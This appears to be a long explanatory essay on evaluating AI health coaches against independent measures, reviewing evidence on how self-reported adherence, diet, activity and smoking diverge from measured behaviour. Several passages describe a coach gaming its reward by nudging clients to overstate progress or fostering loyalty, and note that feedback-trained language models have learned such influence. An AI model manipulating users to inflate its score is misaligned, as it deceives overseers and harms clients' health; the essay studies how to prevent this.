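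Adherence has the same weakness, because it depends on what the client agreed to do. A coach could talk someone down from 30 minutes of walking to 10, and the client could then truthfully report full adherence. An independent questionnaire should therefore ask how many minutes they walked. But scoring those minutes against a fixed target would penalize a coach that sensibly tells someone with a sore knee to walk less. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when people's preferences change, and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

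### Separation in practice

The simplest way to separate the coach from the measurement is a fixed questionnaire whose answers the coach never sees. At the end of each month, a clinic or survey company could ask all clients on how many of the past seven days they walked for at least 20 minutes. It would include people who had stopped using the coach, so that a version of the coach couldn't score better by driving away clients who were struggling. The coach shouldn't know when the questionnaire is due or mention it. Otherwise it could inflate the answers by telling clients the day before that "every little walk counts".

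Hiding the answers from the coach achieves little if developers then use them to train it after every conversation. Under a stricter separation, developers don't train the coach on single conversations. They freeze two versions, randomly assign new clients to one or the other, and keep the version with better results. The Delft team did part of this by freezing its algorithms after training, but its coach, Sam, still collected the effort ratings used as the outcome.

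Choosing between versions also optimizes the score, but much more slowly. A team that tries 50 versions and keeps the one with the highest reported adherence may still select the one whose clients exaggerate most. But errors in the reports have far fewer chances to influence the coach when the team chooses a few times a year than when it updates the coach after every answer.

A third option is to let the coach learn but limit how far its policy can move from one that people have vetted. In the first section's example, the plain message gets 50% of clients walking and 55% reporting a walk, while the message that appeals to their wish to please gets 45% walking and 62.5% reporting a walk. Suppose the vetted coach uses the second message 10% of the time, so that 49.5% of its clients walk. A coach that learned freely from reports would end up using that message every time, and the share who walk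 would fall to 45%. If no message could become more than twice as common as in the vetted policy, the coach could use the second message at most 20% of the time, and the share would fall only to 49%.

The cap also limits the benefit of good messages. If a message that raised walking by 10 points started at 10% of all messages sent, the cap would limit the further gain to one point, while always using the message would add nine.

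Chatbot developers often use a softer limit, in which the system maximizes

reward − *β* × log(new probability of the message / vetted probability)

With *β* = 0.1, the pleasing message's share would rise from 10% to 19%, and with *β* = 0.02 it would rise to 83%. To choose a safe value, the team needs to know roughly how much the reports are inflated, and it doesn't.

Everitt and colleagues examine a related method called quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among options that score above a threshold. If 20 wordings pass the threshold, two of them by inflating reports, the coach uses one of those two 10% of the time. A coach that always chose the highest-scoring wording might use one every time. The method works best when good options far outnumber corrupt ones. There seem to be no published tests of any of these limits on a health coach.

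### The diabetes-prevention trial

The trial of the Sweetch app judged an AI coach on outcomes that the app didn't measure. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) randomly referred 368 adults with prediabetes and overweight or obesity to the app or to a human-led programme. The trial ran at two US sites from October 2021 to December 2024, and both programmes lasted 12 months.

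The main outcome used HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar levels over the past few months. To succeed, participants had to keep their HbA1c below 6.5% throughout and meet at least one of these targets at 12 months:

- They lost at least 5% of their weight.
- They lost at least 4% and did at least 150 minutes of physical activity a week.
- They lowered their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points.

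*Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024) sets out the measurement plan. Research staff weighed participants and tested their blood at the start, at six months and at 12 months. Participants wore a wrist monitor for one week a month without seeing its readings, and the researchers counted unworn time as inactivity. Participants also reported their own activity every month, but the researchers used those reports only for comparison with the monitor's readings.

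The research coordinators knew which programme each person was in, and only the statistician who analysed the main outcome was blinded. But the coordinators had little room to favour one group when reading a digital scale, and according to Johns Hopkins Medicine, the coaching programmes had no access to the overall results.

In the lecture *AI for Diabetes Prevention*, Mathioudakis (2026) explained that the app's algorithm learned which prompts, content and timing led users to engage. The trial measured a different outcome and used its own instruments instead of the app's data.

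The results by outcome, most of which come from the review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, show why this matters:

| Outcome | Referred to AI coach | Referred to human coach |
|---|---|---|
| Met the main outcome | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and did 150 minutes of activity a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points* | 26.9% | 26.9% |
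| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |

*Only the 260 participants whose HbA1c was in the prediabetes range at the start.

The AI coach looks clearly better than the human-led programme on completion, but the two were level on the main outcome. Completion was also defined differently for each group, which breaks the MERIT rule on identical measurement. To count as completers, people in the human-led programme had to attend at least eight sessions in the first six months, while app users needed only eight weeks of engagement. Both groups also had to stay involved over at least nine months.

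The trial supports a fairly modest conclusion about the app. The researchers decided in advance to call it noninferior if they could rule out that it was more than 15 points worse than human coaching. They ruled out a deficit of more than 8.2 points, so the app could still be meaningfully worse. No group went without coaching, so the evidence that either programme helped comes from other studies. Abusamaan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which similar lifestyle programmes reduced new cases of diabetes by 41% compared with usual care.

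The app also changed during the trial. The algorithm kept adapting to each user, and the manufacturer could update the app. According to *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, the manufacturer added nutrition tracking mid-trial. The result therefore applies to the service as people received it over three years, and it can't be used to tell which version worked best.

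### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that this is slow. The Sweetch trial took more than three years to compare one coach with one alternative. The app it tested didn't use a language model, and by April 2026 Mathioudakis was already presenting plans for a version that does.

Shorter trials would help. A team could compare two versions after four weeks using step counters without displays. But each client would then contribute only one result, whereas a coach that learns from check-ins gets a new answer every day. If around half of clients adhere, a team with 1,500 new clients a quarter would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in adherence of about seven percentage points. To detect a difference as small as those between the Delft algorithms, it would need roughly 1,600 clients per version. Frozen comparisons therefore suit large changes to a coach better than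 choices between wordings.

Freezing a coach also limits how well it can personalise. It can still respond to a client's circumstances and history, because freezing fixes the rule for choosing messages and not the messages themselves, but it can't learn from results that a particular client responds better to one kind of message. The evidence so far suggests this loss is small, since the Delft algorithms performed much alike and PEARL's had only a modest advantage over random nudges. The loss will grow if coaches get better at learning.

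A coach should be able to ask how the walk went, and separation allows this. The coach can use the answer to decide what to say next, as long as the answer doesn't count towards its score. The WhatsApp walking coach described earlier worked this way. Tracking also seems to be useful in itself. Of 128 Sweetch users surveyed after a year, half agreed that the digital scale had helped them reach their goals, compared with 29% for the push notifications. A team would therefore need to keep the coach's own measurements and add independent ones, which costs more and takes more effort from clients.

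The hardest objection to answer is that clients may still want to please the coach when someone else asks the questions. French and colleagues warn that trial participants may exaggerate the benefits of a treatment they believe should be more widely available. A client who has grown fond of a coach could do the same on an anonymous form.

Suppose 50% of version A's clients walk and 45% of version B's do, and that *s* is 0.95 for both. If B's clients are more loyal, *f* on the independent questionnaire might be 0.25 for B and 0.10 for A. Reported adherence would then be 56.5% for B and 52.5% for A, so the team would keep B, the worse version. Separation does stop the coach from learning to produce that loyalty conversation by conversation, which language models trained on users' feedback have learned to do in experiments. But it can't make the answers accurate, so a team that relies on an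 independent questionnaire still needs to check some of them against measured behaviour.

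## How far reports and measured behaviour differ

An independent questionnaire, like a coach's own check-in, is useful only if people's answers change with their behaviour. Researchers have compared the two for many behaviours, and they usually report how far the average answer overstates the average behaviour. But a coach's designer needs to know the slope, *s* − *f*, and how steady *s* and *f* are from one message to the next.

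### Medicines

VOICE, a trial of drugs to prevent HIV, produced one of the widest recorded gaps between reported and measured adherence. It enrolled 5,029 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe and asked them to take tablets or apply a vaginal gel every day. *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures* (van der Straten, Brown and colleagues, 2016) examines a random sample of 472 women who had received an active drug. For one quarterly visit per woman, it compares her account of the past seven days with the drug level in her blood or on a vaginal swab.

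The test was lenient, since a woman failed it only if her drug level matched no use at all in the past week. Even so, 69% of the tablet group and 65% of the gel group failed. In face-to-face interviews, only 4% and 2% said they had taken no dose that week. The women also answered the same question alone at a computer. Treating the drug test as the truth gives these error rates:

| | Used the product and said so (*s*) | Didn't use it but said they had (*f*) | Slope |
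|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets, interviewer | 98 of 98 (1.00) | 197 of 208 (0.95) | 0.05 |
| Tablets, computer | 98 of 98 (1.00) | 197 of 216 (0.91) | 0.09 |
| Gel, interviewer | 57 of 57 (1.00) | 94 of 98 (0.96) | 0.04 |
| Gel, computer | 56 of 57 (0.98) | 93 of 101 (0.92) | 0.06 |

People who said they had not taken their tablets were almost always telling the truth, but a "yes" was weak evidence that someone had taken them. If a coach's users misreported at the rates in the second row, a message that raised tablet use from 31% to 41% would raise reported use only from 93.9% to 94.8%. Detecting the effect would take about 10,800 answers per message, compared with 360 drug tests.

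A popular app could collect that many answers. The more serious problem is that *f* would have to be nearly the same for both messages. If the worse message raised *f* by 1.3 points, it would look as good as the better one. With the milder error rates used earlier (*s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.20), *f* would have to rise by 15 points to hide an improvement from 50% to 60%.

The women were not much more candid when answering on a computer, although people in the virtual-interviewer experiment had been more willing to disclose when they believed no human was listening. Counting leftover tablets and gel applicators was no more accurate than asking the women. Van der Straten and colleagues then combined the interview, the computer answers and the counts in one model. Given one user and one non-user, the model identified the user 63% of the time for tablets and 59% for gel, compared with 50% by guessing.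 Few personal characteristics helped identify women who overstated their use. In the tablet group, married women were about a third less likely to overstate it, and women who were very worried about HIV were 30% more likely.

Interviews suggest that many women joined the trial for the health care and regular HIV tests, were afraid of the drugs, and hid their non-use so that they could stay in the trial. Staff had tried to counsel them without judgement. A coach's client usually has less to lose, so errors may not be this large for every coach. But a client whose insurer gives a discount for adherence has a somewhat similar reason to hide non-adherence.

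Similar trials show that the gap can vary enormously while reports stay the same. *A systematic review of adherence to oral pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV* gives these figures for daily tablets:

| Trial | Participants | Self-reported adherence | Drug detected, HIV-negative participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEM-PrEP | Women in Kenya, Tanzania and South Africa | 95% | 24% |
| iPrEx | Men who have sex with men and transgender women, worldwide | 95% | 51% |
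| TDF2 | Heterosexual adults in Botswana | 94% | 80% |

If both columns are shares of participants and every user reported use, *f* was 0.93 in FEM-PrEP, 0.90 in iPrEx and 0.70 in TDF2. The three trials would have tied if ranked by self-reported adherence. The drug figures may themselves overstate adherence. *Accuracy of Self-Report and Pill-Count Measures of Adherence*, on FEM-PrEP, points out that blood levels may reflect only the last few days, and that some people take the drug just before a visit.

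Reported and measured adherence also differ widely for children's inhalers. *Aerosol Therapy in Asthma* (Morton, Elphick and colleagues, 2020) cites an American trial with 250 children in which perceived adherence was 85% and objectively measured adherence was 25%. That trial, *Adherence Feedback to Improve Asthma Outcomes Among Inner-City Children* (Otsuki, Eakin and colleagues, 2009), used pharmacy refills as its objective measure, so the 25% describes medicine that families collected, and actual use may have been lower.

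Inhaler use varies widely between groups of children. Morton and colleagues list 22 studies that used electronic monitors, and average adherence in the studies' control groups ranged from 28% to 92%. Doctors are poor at guessing which patients overstate their adherence. In one study, they identified only 55% of the patients whose reports were inaccurate.

### Where reports and monitors agreed

Kidney-transplant patients gave much better reports. For *Accuracy and concordance of measurement methods to assess non-adherence after renal transplantation* (2020), Lieb, Hepp and colleagues gave 78 patients in Erlangen, Germany, an electronic pillbox for three months and phoned them every two weeks to ask about lapses. The pillbox generally recorded more lapses for patients who reported more, with agreement scores between 0.63 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Lieb and colleagues conclude that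 self-reports and electronic monitors measure non-adherence equally accurately.

The number of lapses supports a less generous conclusion. These are the averages per patient over the whole study:

| Lapse | Recorded by the pillbox | Reported by the patient | Reported as a share of recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dose | 0.83 | 0.26 | 31% |
| Missed it or took it more than 2 hours off schedule | 2.19 | 0.94 | 43% |
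| Missed it or took it more than 30 minutes off schedule | 8.44 | 5.80 | 69% |

Patients reported fewer than a third as many missed doses as the pillbox recorded. If all the reported misses were real, *f* for a missed dose was about 0.69. The overall averages were still almost identical, at over 99% reported and about 99% measured, because patients missed so few doses. A small gap between averages therefore doesn't guarantee a steep slope.

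The study's conditions also favoured agreement between the reports and the pillbox. Patients knew that the pillbox was recording them, and the researchers used patients' notes to correct its records, so the two measures weren't fully independent. Of the 184 people they reached by phone, 76 completed the study, and those 76 took nearly all their pills. People who take their medicine less reliably may also report it less accurately.

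Patients did at least admit to problems that their doctors missed. At the start of the study, 22 patients reported non-adherence in a questionnaire. Their kidney specialists rated only five patients as non-adherent, three of whom were among the 22. An AI coach that learned from clinicians' impressions instead of patients' answers could well do worse.

### Diaries filled in afterwards

A diary is meant to reduce forgetting by having people record things as they happen. Stone, Shiffman and colleagues (2002) tested whether people do this in *Patient non-compliance with paper diaries*. Patients with chronic pain were asked to record their pain at three set times a day for 21 days. One group used paper cards in a binder that secretly logged when it was open, and another used an electronic diary that time-stamped each entry.

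In *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003), the paper group handed in cards for 90% of the assigned times, each dated within 15 minutes of the assigned time. Logs of when their binders were opened showed that they had completed only 11% on time. The binders stayed shut on 32% of days, yet patients handed in more than 90% of the cards for those days too. The electronic group completed 94% of entries on time.

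The electronic diary also had features to encourage people to use it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the time stamp. Still, the result is mildly reassuring about AI coaches that work by chat. The software records when each answer arrives, so a client can't fill in two weeks of check-ins at once and pass them off as daily ones. But a time stamp only shows when someone answered, and a client who always replies promptly can still be wrong every time about whether they walked the day before.

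Diary errors can also grow over time. In *Peak flow diaries in childhood asthma are unreliable*, children measured how fast they could breathe out and wrote down the result, while a device recorded the measurements electronically. Reported completion was 95.7%, but actual completion was 77.1%. The share of correct entries fell from 56% in the first week to under 50% in the last, mostly because children invented more of them. A growing error can mislead a coach that compares last month's highest-scoring message with this month's, though it is harmless if the coach compares messages sent in the same week.

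### Physical activity

In *A comparison of direct versus self-report measures for assessing physical activity in adults*, Prince, Adamo and colleagues (2008) reviewed studies that compared questionnaires or diaries with direct measures such as accelerometers, which record movement. Correlations between the two ranged from −0.71 to 0.96 and were mostly low to moderate. Some groups overstated their activity and others understated it, with no clear pattern.

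Some of that disagreement comes from the question asked. Tucker, Welk and Beyler (2011) used a US national survey in which adults reported their exercise and also wore an accelerometer. By self-report, 62% met the national activity guidelines, compared with 9.6% by accelerometer. If everyone who met the guidelines said so, *f* was about 0.58. But a monitor worn at the waist barely registers cycling or lifting weights, and someone can honestly consider a stroll brisk when the device classes it as light. Asking whether a client took a particular 20-minute walk leaves less room for interpretation, so its *f* should be lower. It is hard to say how much lower, because most of these comparisons use questionnaires about a typical week.

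In *Designing an AI Health Coach and Studying its Utility*, Mohan, Venkatakrishnan and Hartzler (2020) describe a coach that relied on such a questionnaire. The coach set walking goals for 21 adults with diabetes and depression, after first asking how much exercise they usually did. Several gave figures well above what they logged in the first week. Both figures were self-reports, so the comparison shows that the two kinds of report can't be used interchangeably, but not how much anyone walked.

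The mistake also lasted, because the coach's estimate of what a person could do could never fall below their first answer. An optimistic client therefore kept getting goals that were too hard. The more people had overstated their usual exercise, the fewer successes they reported. One participant started on the highest possible goal, 30 minutes of brisk walking five times a week, and did less than half of it in the first week. A coach with a perfect sensor for its reward could still make this mistake if it relied on a self-report to set the first goal.

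### Diet

Nutrition researchers have an unusually good way to check how much people say they eat, called the doubly labelled water method. A person drinks water containing rare, harmless forms of hydrogen and oxygen. Both leave the body in water, but some of the oxygen also leaves as carbon dioxide. Researchers use urine samples to measure how fast each form leaves. They use the difference to calculate how much carbon dioxide the person produced, and so how much energy the person burned. If the person's weight is stable, they must have eaten about as much energy as they burned.

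In the OPEN study, Subar, Kipnis and colleagues (2003) used this method with 484 adults in Maryland. When recalling everything they had eaten in the past 24 hours, men understated their energy intake by 12–14% and women by 16–20%. On a questionnaire about their usual diet over the past year, men understated it by 31–36% and women by 34–38%. Asking about the past day roughly halved the error, which is encouraging for a coach that checks in daily.

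The error can be much larger among people who are struggling with their weight, who might turn to a diet coach. Lichtman and colleagues (1992) studied ten people with obesity who said they couldn't lose weight even on fewer than 1,200 calories a day. On average, the participants understated what they ate by 47% and overstated their physical activity by 51%.

In 2015, researchers disagreed over what to do about such errors. In *Energy balance measurement*, Dhurandhar, Schoeller and colleagues urged scientists to stop using self-reported energy intake, even where they had nothing to replace it with. They argued that the errors are too large and systematic, and that a misleading number is worse than none. In *Addressing Current Criticism Regarding the Value of Self-Report Dietary Data*, Subar, Freedman and colleagues agreed that nobody should treat reported energy as true energy intake, but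 they wanted to keep collecting dietary reports because these also show which foods people eat and in what proportions.

Subar and colleagues' case for self-reported diet data depends partly on errors that cancel. In the OPEN study's 24-hour recalls, men understated protein by 11–12%, about as much as they understated energy, so the reported share of energy from protein was wrong by only a few percent. Dhurandhar and colleagues' warning about self-reported energy intake applies to a coach that rewards low calorie counts, since a client can lower the count by not reporting biscuits. Rewarding the proportions of the diet would be safer, but it assumes that people understate all foods equally, which is probably false if they are more embarrassed to report biscuits than lentils. This is hard to check because most foods have no equivalent of doubly labelled water.

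### Smoking

Reports of smoking are fairly accurate on average. *The validity of self-reported smoking* (Patrick, Cheadle and colleagues, 1994) pooled 51 comparisons with biochemical tests. About 87.5% of people who tested as smokers said they smoked, and 89% of those who tested as non-smokers said they didn't. For a coach that rewards abstinence, *s* is therefore 0.89 and *f* is 0.125, which gives a slope of 0.77.

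Accuracy varied widely around these averages, however, and the reports were more accurate in observational studies than in treatment trials. Smokers who have just spent weeks with a coach have more reason to claim success than people filling in a general health survey. Even at the average error rates, many claims would be false when few people quit. If 20% of clients had stopped smoking, 27.8% would say they had, and more than a third of those claims would be false.

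Tests for smoking have limits too. A breath test detects smoking only within about the past day. A test for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, can detect it for several days, but people using nicotine patches also test positive. Neither test can confirm that someone has gone a month without a cigarette.

### Forgetting or wanting to look good

Forgetting and social-desirability bias can both lead a client to overstate what they did, but only social-desirability bias is likely to depend much on how the coach worded its message. A coach can reduce forgetting by asking sooner.

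The direction of the errors suggests that people weren't simply forgetting. If poor memory had caused the errors in VOICE, some of the women who used the product should have said they didn't, but almost none did. Few people could honestly forget going a whole week without a tablet. The patients who filled in diary cards for days when they hadn't opened the binder weren't forgetting either.

One-sided errors can be honest, though. Someone who forgets an evening pill usually doesn't know they missed it, so they sincerely report taking it. Some of the unreported missed doses in the transplant study may have been forgotten in this way. But those patients reported a much larger share of their small timing lapses than of their missed doses. If forgetting were the only cause, we would expect the opposite, since a missed dose should be easier to remember than one taken 40 minutes late. Lieb and colleagues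 suggest that patients may prefer to hide the more serious lapses.

A more direct approach is to measure how strongly people tend to present themselves in a good light. Adams, Matthews and colleagues (2005) did this with a questionnaire in *The effect of social desirability and social approval on self-reports of physical activity*, and compared 81 women's reported activity with measurements from doubly labelled water and an activity monitor. Women with higher scores overstated their activity more when recalling the past seven days. A stronger wish for praise, measured separately, was weakly associated with lower reports relative to measured activity on 24-hour recalls.

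Personal traits seem to explain only part of the error in self-reports. Tooze, Subar and colleagues (2004) looked for predictors of understated energy intake among the OPEN volunteers. Social desirability, body mass index and eating habits were among the best predictors for the 24-hour recalls. Even the best models explained no more than a quarter of the variation between people, and about a tenth for the questionnaire about the past year.

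Bias from a stable trait is also easier for a coach to handle, since most of a habitual exaggerator's error cancels if the coach learns separately for each client. Personality questionnaires don't measure pressure from the situation, such as the VOICE participants' fear of losing their health care or a client's wish not to disappoint a friendly coach. That pressure can change from one conversation to the next.

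### When there is no room to improve

Reports can also fail because people's answers are close to the top of the scale, which researchers call a ceiling effect. In VOICE, women rated on a six-point scale how well they had managed to use the product as instructed over the past four weeks. Most chose a high rating whether or not the tests found any drug.

Suppose a client overstates her adherence by 30 percentage points, up to the scale's maximum of 100%. When she takes 60% of her pills, she reports 90%. If a better message gets her to 80%, she reports 100%, so a gain of 20 points appears as 10, and any further improvement doesn't appear at all. A candid client who made the same progress would report all of it, so a coach that pools their answers will again give candid clients more weight.

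With yes-or-no answers, the ceiling is a shallow slope, meaning that reported adherence rises only slightly as actual adherence rises. The figures for children's inhalers, 85% reported and 25% measured, imply that at least 80% of missed doses were reported as taken (*f* ≥ 0.80), if both figures are shares of doses. *Are digital health interventions acceptable and effective at improving medication adherence* describes a Chinese trial with 96 young children, in which reminders and weekly feedback raised adherence, measured by a sensor on the inhaler, from 45.9% in the control group to 80.0%. If parents had reported every dose taken (*s* = 1) and also reported 80% of missed doses as taken (*f* = 0.80), their reports would have shown 89% and 96%, a difference of 7 percentage points instead of 34.

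Most improvements are smaller. Farmer and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 211 people with type 2 diabetes to usual care or to a consultation in which a nurse helped them plan how to take their tablets. Both groups used a container that logged each opening. The nurse's group took their medicine correctly on 77.4% of days and the other group on 69.0%, a difference of 8.4 points that was barely statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 16.7). If self-reports had the same hypothetical error rates as in the inhaler example, they would have shown a difference of 1.7 points, which a trial of that size would almost certainly have missed. Blood sugar didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the higher measured adherence doesn't show that the consultation improved patients' health.

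Designers can get more information from self-reports by asking about smaller lapses. Transplant patients had ten times as many lapses on the 30-minute standard as missed doses, and reported a larger share of those lapses. Asking "How many times were you more than half an hour late?" should therefore be more informative than asking "Did you take your pills?" However, a coach that learns from the answers will learn to improve punctuality, which matters for transplant drugs but not for the many other medicines that can be taken an hour late without any effect.

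### Which reports could rank a coach's messages

The table uses the error rates above to make a rough comparison between two messages, the better of which raises the true rate by 10 points. The last column shows how much the worse message would have to raise *f* to look equally good.

| Behaviour | *s* | *f* | True rate before the gain | Rise in reported rate | Rise in *f* that would hide the gain |
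|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not smoking | 0.89 | 0.125 | 20% | 7.7 points | 9.6 points |
| Meeting activity guidelines | 1.00 (assumed) | 0.58 | 10% | 4.2 points | 4.6 points |
| Using a child's inhaler | 1.00 (assumed) | 0.80 | 25% | 2.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Taking HIV-prevention tablets | 1.00 | 0.91 | 31% | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |

Where *s* is an assumption, the table shows the best case, since a lower *s* would imply a higher *f* and a shallower slope.

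Reports of recent smoking are the strongest candidate for a reward signal. A coach could probably use them to distinguish messages with clearly different effects, provided clients have nothing to gain or lose by their answers. Reports of small timing lapses also look promising for people who take their medicine conscientiously, though the evidence comes from one small study. Reports of taking HIV-prevention tablets and of children's inhaler use are too fragile, because a slight change in candour would be enough to reverse the ranking of messages. The HIV trials show that *f* can differ by more than 20 points between groups of people.

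The accuracy of exercise and diet reports is harder to judge. The usual questionnaires perform poorly, but a coach would ask the next day about a single walk or meal, and researchers have rarely compared answers to such specific questions with sensor data. Reports of preparatory activities, such as those in the Delft coach, can't be judged because there is no measured behaviour to compare them with.

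Even for smoking, the evidence doesn't quite show what a coach needs to know, which is whether the same client's reports rise when their behaviour does, and whether the rise is the same after every kind of message. Most of these studies compare different people at one time, so they show only whether people who report more also do more. Trials that change how clinicians talk to patients could help, but they seldom measure both reports and behaviour. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of doctor–patient communication on medication adherence and blood pressure control*, found seven randomized trials in people with high blood pressure, most of which trained clinicians to communicate better. Six measured adherence only by questionnaire, so they can't distinguish patients who took more pills from patients who had become more inclined to say they did.

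## Whether being asked changes what people do or only what they say

By 1970, behaviour therapists knew that people who record a habit often change it. Orne (1970), in *From the subject's point of view, when is behavior private*, describes doctors who asked patients with obesity to keep a food diary to find out how much they ate before treatment. Patients who kept accurate diaries usually lost weight. A scale reading doesn't depend on what the patient reports, so keeping the diary must have changed what they ate. Orne also noted that it was hard to persuade patients to keep an honest diary.

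An AI coach's check-ins might also help clients by changing what they do (behavioural reactivity), or they might change only the answers (reporting reactivity).

### Recording as a treatment

Therapists turned this side effect into a technique called self-monitoring. Nelson and Hayes (1981), in *Theoretical Explanations for Reactivity in Self-Monitoring*, compare three accounts of why it works. Frederick Kanfer thought people who record a behaviour judge it against their own standards, then reward or punish themselves. Howard Rachlin thought making the record reminds them of the behaviour's eventual consequences. Nelson and Hayes argue that the whole procedure, including the therapist's instructions and the diary, acts as a reminder. On any of these accounts, a daily message from a coach could also change behaviour.

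The effect depends on what people record. *Self-monitoring in the treatment of obesity* (1974) assigned 70 overweight people to five groups for four weeks. People who recorded only their weight did no better than an untreated group, but those who also recorded calories did as well as two groups that saw a therapist every week. Recording calories may have helped because it makes people notice each meal while they can still eat less of it.

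Richard McFall asked half the smokers in his psychology class to count their cigarettes and the other half to count the times they felt like smoking but didn't. Non-smoking classmates had already been secretly counting the smokers' cigarettes for two weeks, and they kept counting. The students who counted cigarettes smoked more in class than before, and those who counted resisted urges smoked less.

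Orne doubted that McFall's result would occur elsewhere. McFall smoked in front of the class despite a "No Smoking" sign, and the students smoked where he could see them and could probably guess what he hoped each group would do. Several smokers also invented some of their records, reporting cigarettes for a day when the class didn't meet. An AI coach that asks "how many cravings did you get through?" also hints at the desired answer, and unlike McFall, it can't see whether the client smokes.

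### The effect of a question alone

The question-behaviour effect is the change in a behaviour caused by being asked about it. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 randomized trials of this effect, with about 104,000 people. Most compared people who completed a questionnaire or interview with people who didn't. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, down from 0.09 in an earlier version of the review.

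An effect of 0.06 is very small. If people's daily steps have a standard deviation of 2,700, it amounts to about 160 steps a day. The last column of the table shows what each effect would mean for a yes-or-no behaviour that half of people would have done without being asked.

| Trials | Number | Effect (95% confidence interval) | Share who would do it if asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) | 53% |
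| Preregistered | 6 | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 49% |
| Not preregistered | 37 | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | 54% |
| Questions about behaviour only | 11 | 0.06 (−0.08 to 0.20) | 53% |
| Physical activity | 5 | 0.21 (0.08 to 0.34) | 59% |

The preregistered trials, whose plans were published before they started, found no effect. Publishing the plan first makes it harder to hide a disappointing result. Miles and colleagues also found statistical signs that small trials with null results had gone unpublished. They still think the effect is real, partly because it held up in the trials with the lowest risk of bias. The preregistered trials are also a poor guide to coaching on habits such as daily walks, because two-thirds of their participants were in a single trial. That trial sent people a questionnaire about bowel cancer screening and checked whether they returned a screening kit months later.

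The figure for physical activity is more relevant and more encouraging, but it is probably too high. It comes from five trials with only 1,171 people in total, and none of the trials was preregistered.

Trials that relied on self-report and trials with objective outcomes both found an average effect of 0.06. If being asked mainly changed what people said, the self-report trials should have found larger effects. The similarity is mild evidence that the small effect is a change in behaviour, though the two sets of trials covered different behaviours. Objective outcomes included vaccinations and screening, while trials on drinking mostly relied on self-report.

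The drinking trials show that a reported change is hard to interpret. *Can Simply Answering Research Questions Change Behaviour?* (McCambridge and Kypri, 2011) pooled trials in which some people answered detailed questions about alcohol and others answered few or none. Months later, those who answered more questions reported drinking 13.7 grams less alcohol a week than the others, about one US standard drink (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 27.6). They may have drunk less, or they may have learned from the questions which answers sound bad. *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* recommends that future trials observe the outcome without asking participants anything.

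Even if the question-behaviour effect is real, it only justifies asking clients about their behaviour and doesn't justify rewarding a coach for their answers. If a coach asks every client the same question, the question raises *p* equally for all its messages and doesn't help the coach choose between them. To learn when to ask, a coach would need to know what clients do on days when it doesn't ask, and it has no reports for those days.

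### When people can see their steps

Pedometers have a much larger effect than questions. Chaudhry, Wahlich and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of step-count monitoring interventions on physical activity*, reviewed randomized trials in which one group used a step counter and the other didn't. In the 32 trials that reported change from baseline, the step-counter groups gained this much more than the control groups:

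| Time since the start | Extra steps a day (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 months | 1,126 (787 to 1,466) |
| About 6 months | 1,050 (602 to 1,498) |
| 1 year | 464 (301 to 626) |
| 2 years | 121 (−64 to 306) |
| 3–4 years | 434 (191 to 676) |

Devices counted the steps, so participants weren't just reporting more walking. But many of them also received exercise programmes or advice, so the increase can't be credited entirely to the step counter. *Step Counting* cites an earlier review in which step goals and activity logs seemed to help. Extra counselling or payments apparently didn't help, since Chaudhry and colleagues found that gains were about 800 steps smaller in trials that offered them, although those trials may have differed in other ways.

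Seeing the step count may have a smaller effect. *Expected values for pedometer-determined physical activity in older populations* reports that older adults took about 400 more steps a day when they could read their pedometers than they did later, when researchers had sealed them. Some of that difference may have been the novelty wearing off.

A step counter shows people how far they have walked while there is still time to walk further, whereas a coach that asks on Wednesday about Tuesday's walk is too late to change it. Designers who want the benefit of self-monitoring would probably do better to show clients their steps during the day than to ask more questions.

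### Monitors that give no feedback

Some monitors record behaviour without showing people the result, so any change must come from knowing about the monitoring. Sutton, Kinmonth and colleagues tested this in *Does Electronic Monitoring Influence Adherence to Medication?* (2014) with 226 adults who had type 2 diabetes and high blood sugar. Half received their main diabetes tablets in a container that logged each opening, and a nurse told them so. The others received theirs in ordinary packaging.

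After eight weeks, the container group scored 0.4 points higher on an adherence questionnaire that runs from 5 to 25 (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 0.8). Their HbA1c was 0.09 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.25 to 0.07). Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants averaged 23.6 points at the start, which left little room to improve, and eight weeks may be too short for HbA1c to respond fully. The trial suggests that the container had at most a small effect on adherence.

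Among the 81 people with both measures, questionnaire scores also correlated only weakly (0.27) with the adherence the container recorded, explaining about 7% of its variation. If the container had raised the scores, it would have been hard to tell whether people were taking more tablets or just saying so.

Häusser, Janurek and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence of reactivity in accelerometry‐based measurement of physical activity and sleep*, measured people who didn't know everything the device was recording. Students wore a red motion sensor for one week and a black one for another, in random order. The researchers told them that the red one tracked activity and the black one tracked sleep, but both sensors tracked activity and sleep.

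In the first study, 94 students averaged 11,255 steps a day when they thought the sensor was tracking activity and 11,333 when they thought it was tracking sleep. In the second, 75 students averaged 7,468 and 7,372. Sleep didn't change either.

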